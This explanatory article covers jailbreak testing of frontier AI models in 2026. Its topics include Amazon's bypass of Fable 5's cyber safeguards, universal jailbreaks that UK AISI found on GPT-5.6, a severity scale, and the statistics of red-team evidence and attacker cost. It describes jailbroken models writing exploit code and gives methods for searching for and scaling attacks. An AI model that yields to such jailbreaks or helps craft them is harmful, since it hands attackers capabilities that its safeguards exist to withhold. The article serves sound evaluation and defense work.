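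Finding no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing is a much better result than finding one in seven hours. Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak at a steady average rate of one per 1,000 hours. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then *e*^−3, or about 5%. Finding none in that time would therefore suggest that these testers need more than 1,000 hours on average. It wouldn't show how long a different method would take, and the February attack had already beaten safeguards with a similar record.

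The challenge to Fable 5 came two days after its release. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of June 11 about a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

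On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The two sides described that day differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat.

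### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's main defence was that this gave an attacker nothing new. On the day of the order, it said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

Anthropic gave more detail on June 30, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had also argued against recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, saying that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly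 all new releases.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that its response was "way out of line" with the contents of Amazon's report. She thought the model had done the kind of work defenders need from AI to keep up with attackers. Her opinion is useful because she had read the report, but her copy came from Anthropic.

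The government's case rested more on what Fable 5 might be able to do. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of the underlying Mythos model that posed a threat to national security. An administration official said other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because they didn't surpass the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of dismissing the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

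This suggests a reply to Anthropic's comparison with other models. If a model's safeguards block unusually dangerous abilities, a bypass that reaches only ordinary ones may still be a warning, but it doesn't show that the dangerous ones can be reached. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that the government initially gave the company only verbal evidence.

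Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the bypass did little harm, but it doesn't show that the safeguards worked. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case that its safeguards block as a precaution, and it has listed exploit development among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. Amazon's researchers therefore got the model to do something its safeguards should have stopped, which makes the finding a jailbreak, though a narrow and possibly harmless one.

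### What changed before Fable 5 returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the export controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 after a 19-day suspension. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

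The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates what it calls a safety margin. An attack that gets slightly past the boundary should reach only these low-risk requests. Fable 5 launched with a larger margin than any earlier Claude model. A larger margin doesn't prevent every jailbreak, but it should make the typical one less useful.

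The safeguards have kept changing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes an update that cut the number of biology requests sent to a less capable model by about 85%. A model can refuse fewer harmless questions without answering more dangerous ones, but a July test of these safeguards applies to a version that users no longer have.

### A scale for severity

During the dispute, companies and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes and has levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

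| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or other tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
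| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort an attacker needs once they know the technique | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level but can't lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness. A score of zero for capability gain ends the process, and the jailbreak gets a CJS-0 whatever its breadth.

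Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today scores zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

According to Anthropic, other models could do everything that Fable 5 did in the Amazon finding. If so, the capability gain would be zero, and the finding that led to Fable 5 being offline for 19 days would score CJS-0. The government might not accept that score, because it was concerned about abilities that other models lack.

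The scale measures harm, not how hard a system is to break. As rival models improve, the capability gain from jailbreaking an older system falls, so its jailbreaks may get lower scores even if its safeguards haven't changed. An attack that takes a long conversation can also score low because of the effort involved. But the scale counts human effort, so automating the conversation could raise the score again.

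### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI, which released its GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, reports in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The company is less concerned about narrow jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker grows exponentially.

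An attacker's chance of success depends on what happens after a failed jailbreak. If an attack has 20 steps and each jailbreak attempt has a 50% chance of success, an attacker who must start again after any failure has about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a given run (0.5^20), but one who can retry the failed step needs an average of 40 attempts. OpenAI's argument therefore relies on monitoring and account bans that set attackers back when an attempt fails, or on the jailbreaks making the model worse at the task.

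Human experts at UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised the system card. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks in which the model used software tools, and they didn't seem to reduce its performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

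Later that month, none of the fixed attacks in FAR.AI's leaderboard test proved universal on GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5. The GPT-5.6 result doesn't contradict UK AISI's findings, because OpenAI had acted on the reported jailbreaks by then and UK AISI's experts could tailor their attacks to that system.

OpenAI also tested the GPT-5.6 models without their full outer safeguards, using attackers that probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, so any large gain in the deployed system's resistance to these attacks would have to come from the safeguards around the model. The new safeguards included classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations. OpenAI added these to Sol and the mid-sized Terra, so multi-turn results for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna may not apply to those two models.

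With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model itself. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the share it didn't refuse fell by about four-fifths. OpenAI also says that Astra is more robust over longer runs, based on its own tests and on attacks by internal and external testers.

This is a substantial improvement, but the model is still not immune, because an attacker can try more than once. The outer classifiers would stop some of the attempts that get past the model.

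### Claims of one jailbreak for every model

In July 2026, the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a technique that works on all models. Anthropic disputed Pliny's June post about Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny had also published, along with that post, what was allegedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives its model. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and doesn't treat revealing them as a cybersecurity risk.

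The July claim is plausible if the technique is a general approach that a skilled person adapts to each system, because UK AISI's experts had already broken every system covered by their 2025 report. A single prompt that works unchanged everywhere would have to do far better than any attack in the transfer studies. Pliny's announcement alone isn't evidence that such a prompt exists. Someone other than Pliny would need to test the same prompt successfully on many named systems.

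### What a system can claim in late 2026

The developers don't claim that their models are immune. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and it expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It aims to keep most jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to develop, and detect attacks that succeed, which is why it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes a similar view from OpenAI, that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse".

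Companies benefit from lowering expectations, since a jailbreak then looks less like a failure. But UK AISI's findings independently support their view. A theorem also supports it, showing that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that training leaves possible, although it applies to an idealised model without filters.

None of the leading systems with public results has proved immune to jailbreaks. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, persuasion sometimes worked on its successor, Fable 5.1, and a small share of single attempts got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in Gray Swan's November results.

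The evidence does not establish that any system is free of universal jailbreaks. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the versions of GPT-5.6 that it tested before launch. OpenAI's fixes addressed the attacks that the institute had reported, but others may exist. Anthropic worded its claim about Fable 5 more carefully, saying on June 30 that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak and that experts were still looking.

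The remaining claim is "none found within this effort", which needs a date, a system version and a description of the attackers. This claim was strong for Fable 5 in June 2026, after thousands of hours of testing focused on cybersecurity. FAR.AI's July test supports a similar claim for both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only for fixed attacks.

The claim is weaker for long conversations with an adaptive attacker. Before launch, Anthropic ran an automated attacker against Fable 5 for up to 400 turns, letting it restart or go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models, but most of the tasks were simple. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic was testing its own system, and UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short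 time.

Test results from earlier versions don't automatically apply to Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Even a claim that testers found no universal jailbreak under multi-turn pressure would need new tests on these systems, run by people free to change their attacks as they go.

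## What evidence would show that a model is robust, or a jailbreak universal?

A run of failed attacks can't prove that a system is immune, but it does limit how often attacks of the same kind could succeed. If each attack independently has a chance *p* of working, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high *p* would make a long run of failures very unlikely. Testers usually discard any value that would give the run less than a 5% chance, so the highest value left is the solution of

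(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

highest plausible *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, if a jailbreak fails on every one of n attempts, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about 3/n. After 100 straight failures, the rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. The approximation is slightly too high for short runs, giving 30% after ten failures when the exact limit is 26%.

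### What a thousand failures leave open

In FAR.AI's leaderboard test, none of the 1,000 random combinations of techniques was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. But Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. To be 95% sure that none of 100 million combinations is one, a tester would have to try 95 million of them.

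The bound also applies only to attacks sampled from the researchers' list of 67 techniques, not to other techniques or to an attacker who combines them skilfully. FAR.AI's expert found far more universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini than random search did, so the expert's 500 failed attempts against each of the two stronger systems are useful evidence too. The rule of three doesn't strictly apply to those attempts, because one person chose them all and kept reusing favourite techniques.

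Repeating the same requests can make a test look larger than it is. Timm and colleagues sent Fable 5 360 harmful requests without a jailbreak, ten times each, and got no harmful answers. If those were 3,600 independent tries, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers would be 0.08%. If Fable 5 responds to a given request the same way every time, the repeats add no information and the bound is 3 ÷ 360, or 0.8%. The right figure is probably between the two.

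### Turning failures into a price

FAR.AI's estimate that a universal jailbreak for either system would cost more than $14,200 comes from the same rule. Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who goes through the combinations in random order. The attacker tries each one on eight requests, drops it unless it works on at least four, and puts the survivors through a longer test. The search ends when one passes. Its expected cost is roughly

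cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works × correction for near-duplicates

If at most 3 in 1,000 combinations work, the attacker should expect to test at least 333 to find one. Each combination first gets eight attempts, and those that pass this check get 95 more. If 5% pass, the average is about 13 attempts per combination (8 + 0.05 × 95). Without the first check, the estimated cost of a chemical jailbreak rises from $102 to $719 on Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $3,300 on Gemini.

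The last factor raises the effort an attacker needs when the working jailbreaks are all variations on one idea. Ten versions of one trick give an attacker little more than one chance to find something that works, rather than the ten separate chances that unrelated jailbreaks would give.

The figure of 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. Timm and colleagues wanted a test that would wrongly accept a jailbreak with a 75% success rate no more than 5% of the time, and would accept one with an 85% success rate at least 80% of the time. The number of requests is then

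((1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 102.6

which they round up to 103. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements, and 0.10 is the difference between the two success rates. Smaller differences take many more requests to detect. Telling 80% from 75% would take 441, while telling 95% from 75% would take only 21.

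The leaderboard's test, which requires 54 successes in 72 requests, is less strict. A combination with a true success rate of 70% would pass it about one time in five. This hardly matters for Grok, which had hundreds of universal jailbreaks, but a single borderline pass would be weak evidence that a jailbreak is universal.

The $14,200 bound is the same wherever the researchers found nothing, including Grok in biology, so it can't show which of these systems is harder to break. It also depends on the size of the test, since a larger test with no successes would produce a higher bound for the same system.

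The $14,200 price covers only model queries, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. Collecting and programming the techniques and replacing banned accounts would add to the cost. A skilled attacker, or one who adapts to the system's replies, might spend much less.

### When the judge is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the tester can recognise a success. FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors change a success rate:

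measured rate = share of jailbreaks caught × true rate + share of failures flagged × (1 − true rate)

With FAR.AI's error rates, an attack that really works on 75% of requests would appear to work on about 58%. To score 75%, an attack would have to work on about 98%, so the leaderboard's standard is probably stricter than it looks.

The rule of three also gives a looser bound when a test misses successful jailbreaks. If the test detects only half of the combinations that work, 1,000 apparent failures give an upper bound of 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

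Nobody knows how many jailbreaks the judge misses on the most robust systems. The human-labelled sample included 100 random answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none of them were real jailbreaks according to the final labels. All 246 real jailbreaks in the sample came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge may catch jailbreaks equally well in Claude and GPT answers, but this sample can't confirm it.

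Human labels can also be wrong. Timm and colleagues had reviewers recheck the 84 answers on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, without showing them either verdict. The reviewers sided with the judge on 18, including all five GPT-5.5 answers that had first been labeled jailbreaks. Because nobody rechecked the answers on which the judge and the first label agreed, this process could raise the judge's measured accuracy but not lower it.

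The judge in the MLCommons benchmark had the opposite problem. In a human-labelled sample, it flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Maple and colleagues chose it partly because it missed few unsafe answers, and accepted more false alarms in return. But these error rates can't have held across the whole benchmark, so readers can't use them to correct the published results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would give even a perfectly safe model an unsafe rate of 37.9%, and the average rate under attack was only 18.65%. The labelled sample may have contained a higher share of answers that were hard to judge.

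If a judge made the same errors on every system, it would distort the success rates but usually not the ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge distorts the ranking too. Two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks caught | 76% | 90% |
| Failures wrongly flagged | 16% | 30% |
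| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 percentage points worse only because of the judge's errors. This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of answering safely for a harmful answer, an error that was rare with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and each attack.

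### Models that look safer under attack

Three models in the MLCommons benchmark (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had a negative resilience gap, meaning a smaller share of their answers was unsafe when they were attacked than when they were given plain requests.

The models may really have been more careful. A prompt that looks like a jailbreak can make a model refuse a request that it would otherwise have answered. Maple and colleagues may test in future work whether models refuse because of a prompt's style or the harm in the request.

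The models may also have failed to understand some of the altered requests, as can happen with ciphers. The result could be the same if the judge failed to decode a disguised answer, though human reviewers might notice that error.

Some negative gaps could also be due to chance. Each model received 264 plain requests. If it gave unsafe answers to 10% of them, the margin of error would be about 3.6 points either way. The results for each type of harm are less certain, because they rest on 24 plain requests to each of eight models. The 1.56% rate for violent crime comes from three unsafe answers out of 192. Sexual content was the only category with a negative gap overall. Its rate of unsafe answers fell from 20.3% to 17.7%, a drop well within the margin of error.

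Even a real negative gap doesn't mean that every attack fails, because the average can hide one attack that works very well.

### When success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates can show which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each estimate is accurate. Researchers can meet the first condition by stating what counts as success, what range of requests the result should apply to, and what the attacker can do.

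One published comparison tested two attacks on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. The new attack, which varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an established suffix attack. But the new attack had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the suffix attack had one, so the extra tries could account for much of the difference.

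When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with Llama 2 models, the success rate of a single try stayed near 20% under most settings. Settings with more randomness raised the chance of at least one success in 49 tries, but only because they spread the successes over more requests. The original study had therefore found a good way to use many tries but hadn't shown that its attack was better than the other attack.

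### Weak attackers

A system can also pass a test because the attacker wasn't good enough. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, studied this in more than 500 pairs of models, with one model attacking the other. They removed the refusal training from 22 open-weight models so that they would agree to act as attackers. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, using two adaptive attacks. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

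More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. Success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's. The typical relationship was

log-odds of success = 1.5 × (log-odds of attacker's score − log-odds of target's score) − 0.7

The table applies this formula to an attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest one in the study.

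| Target's score (%) | Predicted success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 66 |
| 62 | 33 |
| 75 | 17 |
| 85 | 7 |

For an attacker that scores 90%, the formula predicts a success rate of about 50% against the target in the last row. The study included no attacker that capable, so the prediction is only a rough guide. A tester who saw only the last row might miss this possibility and conclude that the target had strong safeguards.

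Safeguards can make a model much harder to jailbreak than its capability would predict. The Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B resisted even far more capable attackers, and Panfilov and colleagues excluded them when calculating the typical relationship between capability and attack success. A tester can check for this effect by using several attackers of increasing strength. If the success rate stays low as the attackers improve, the safeguards are probably the reason. If it climbs steadily, the early attacks failed mostly because the attackers were weak.

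A later version of the study, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, covers more than 600 pairs and four attacks and reaches the same main conclusions. In both versions, an attacker's success correlated more closely with its scores in the social sciences than in science and engineering. But MMLU-Pro is only a proxy for skill at jailbreaking. A model trained specifically to attack others could do much better than its score suggests, and human attackers carry what they learn from one request to the next. An attacker's record against other systems is therefore better evidence of its strength than a general test score.

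Panfilov and colleagues expect human attackers to become less effective as models surpass them, but in 2026 human experts at the UK AI Security Institute were still finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its release.

### What to report about a multi-turn test

Multi-turn results are especially hard to compare because a conversation can involve many hidden attempts. Suppose a study describes an attack as having ten turns. If the attacker can retry each message three times and start over five times, the target may receive up to 240 messages for one request (10 × 4 × 6). A report should therefore include at least these details:

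| Detail | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Turns | The maximum number of messages in one conversation |
| Retries | How often the attacker can replace a message that failed |
| Resets | How often the attacker can go back or start again, and whether with a new plan |
| Judge | Who or what decides on success, how often it errs, and whether the attacker sees its verdicts |
| Stopping rule | What ends the attack, and whether a success on any turn counts or only one on the last |

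The number of complete runs matters as much as the number of plans. In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues compared an attack that tried a new plan on every run with one that repeated a single plan and let the wording vary at random. Given enough runs, the two attacks reached similar success rates.

The stopping rule can also magnify the judge's errors. If an attack stops at the first answer that the judge flags, each harmless answer is another chance for a false alarm. With FAR.AI's false-alarm rate of 2.3% and independent errors, a conversation with ten harmless answers would count as a success 21% of the time, and one with 50 would do so 69% of the time. Researchers can reduce this problem by having people check the answers that ended the attacks.

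Testers should fix the number of attempts before they start. Otherwise they can stop early if they want a system to look safe, or keep going if they want an attack to look strong. Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, also call for setting this limit in advance. They didn't treat a high success rate as stronger evidence if the number of attempts or the judge was unclear.

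### Evidence that a system is robust

A developer could support a claim like this: "In March, ten experienced people and an automated attacker with 200 messages per request spent 500 hours attacking version 2.1 of our system with its standard filters on. None of them found a jailbreak that worked on 75% of our biology requests." The claim is narrow, but another tester could check it and a buyer could tell what it covers.

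The claim specifies the version and the filters. It should also specify the level of reasoning, because all three can change the result. It is limited to biology because a system can be strong in one domain and weak in others, as Grok 4.5 was. A company that wants to claim general robustness has to test every domain the claim covers.

Attackers have to be free to adapt over many turns, restart conversations and combine techniques, because fixed attacks can miss weaknesses that tailored ones find. They should also make enough attempts to support the claim being tested. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a success.

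A good test also shows that the attackers can succeed, since the failure of attacks that have never broken any system isn't very informative. FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 means more because the same set of attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini. The tester should also measure how often the system refuses harmless requests in the same domain.

The developer then has to repeat the test after each change to the model or its filters. Attackers also improve, so a result can go out of date even if the system stays the same. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out, because attackers can use it to write jailbreaks. Repeating the old attacks would show whether an update had reopened a known weakness, but new attackers need to be free to try different ones.

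### Evidence that a jailbreak is universal

Someone who claims to have a universal jailbreak should say whether it works on most harmful requests to one system or on many different models. The second claim is much harder to support. It requires a fixed technique, not a prompt that a skilled person rewrites for each model. A program that rewrites prompts can count as a fixed technique if its settings and number of attempts stay the same for every model.

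The tester should choose the models before trying the jailbreak. Otherwise someone could try it on ten models, report only the six that broke and truthfully say that it worked on all six. MLCommons, for example, ranked open-weight models by recent downloads and took no more than one from each company in each size class. It also meant to exclude every model used to build the attacks, but it included one, Qwen2.5 7B, by mistake. Maple and colleagues disclosed that this model's result might make it look less resilient than it is.

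The rule of three applies to successes as well as failures. If a jailbreak works on all 20 models in a random sample, up to about 15% of models could still resist it. About 60 successes in a row would support the claim that it works on at least 95% of models, but no sample can prove that it works on every model. Closely related models add less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

This kind of test is feasible because sending 103 requests to each of 60 models would take about 6,200 attempts, far fewer than FAR.AI's leaderboard test required.

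The requests should be new to the attacker, because a prompt tuned on one set of requests may work only on that set. FAR.AI partly follows this rule. Its second stage uses requests that weren't in the first, but the final 72 include the 32 used in the first two stages. A combination reaches the final stage only by doing well on those 32, so its final score may be slightly too high. A stricter test would count only the other 40.

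The tester also needs to know how the models would answer without the jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks and sent each one, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B 50 times. With sampling set to be very random, the model gave at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison succeeded on 88% with about the same number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference isn't exact, but the jailbreak may have added very little.

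Some of those requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A fair control uses clearly harmful requests and tests the plain versions with the same settings, judge and number of tries as the jailbreak.

Finally, someone other than the discoverer should repeat the test. Maple and colleagues couldn't always reproduce the attack success rates that earlier papers reported. They suggest that the papers defined success differently, that the original models were easier to break, or that the attacks didn't transfer well to other models.

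Others can replicate a jailbreak's results without the jailbreak being published. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private but lets authorised auditors examine them, and FAR.AI shares the full version of its report with AI developers, government bodies and established security researchers who ask for it. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak could give it to auditors or researchers like these, who would choose the models and requests to test it on and publish only the results.
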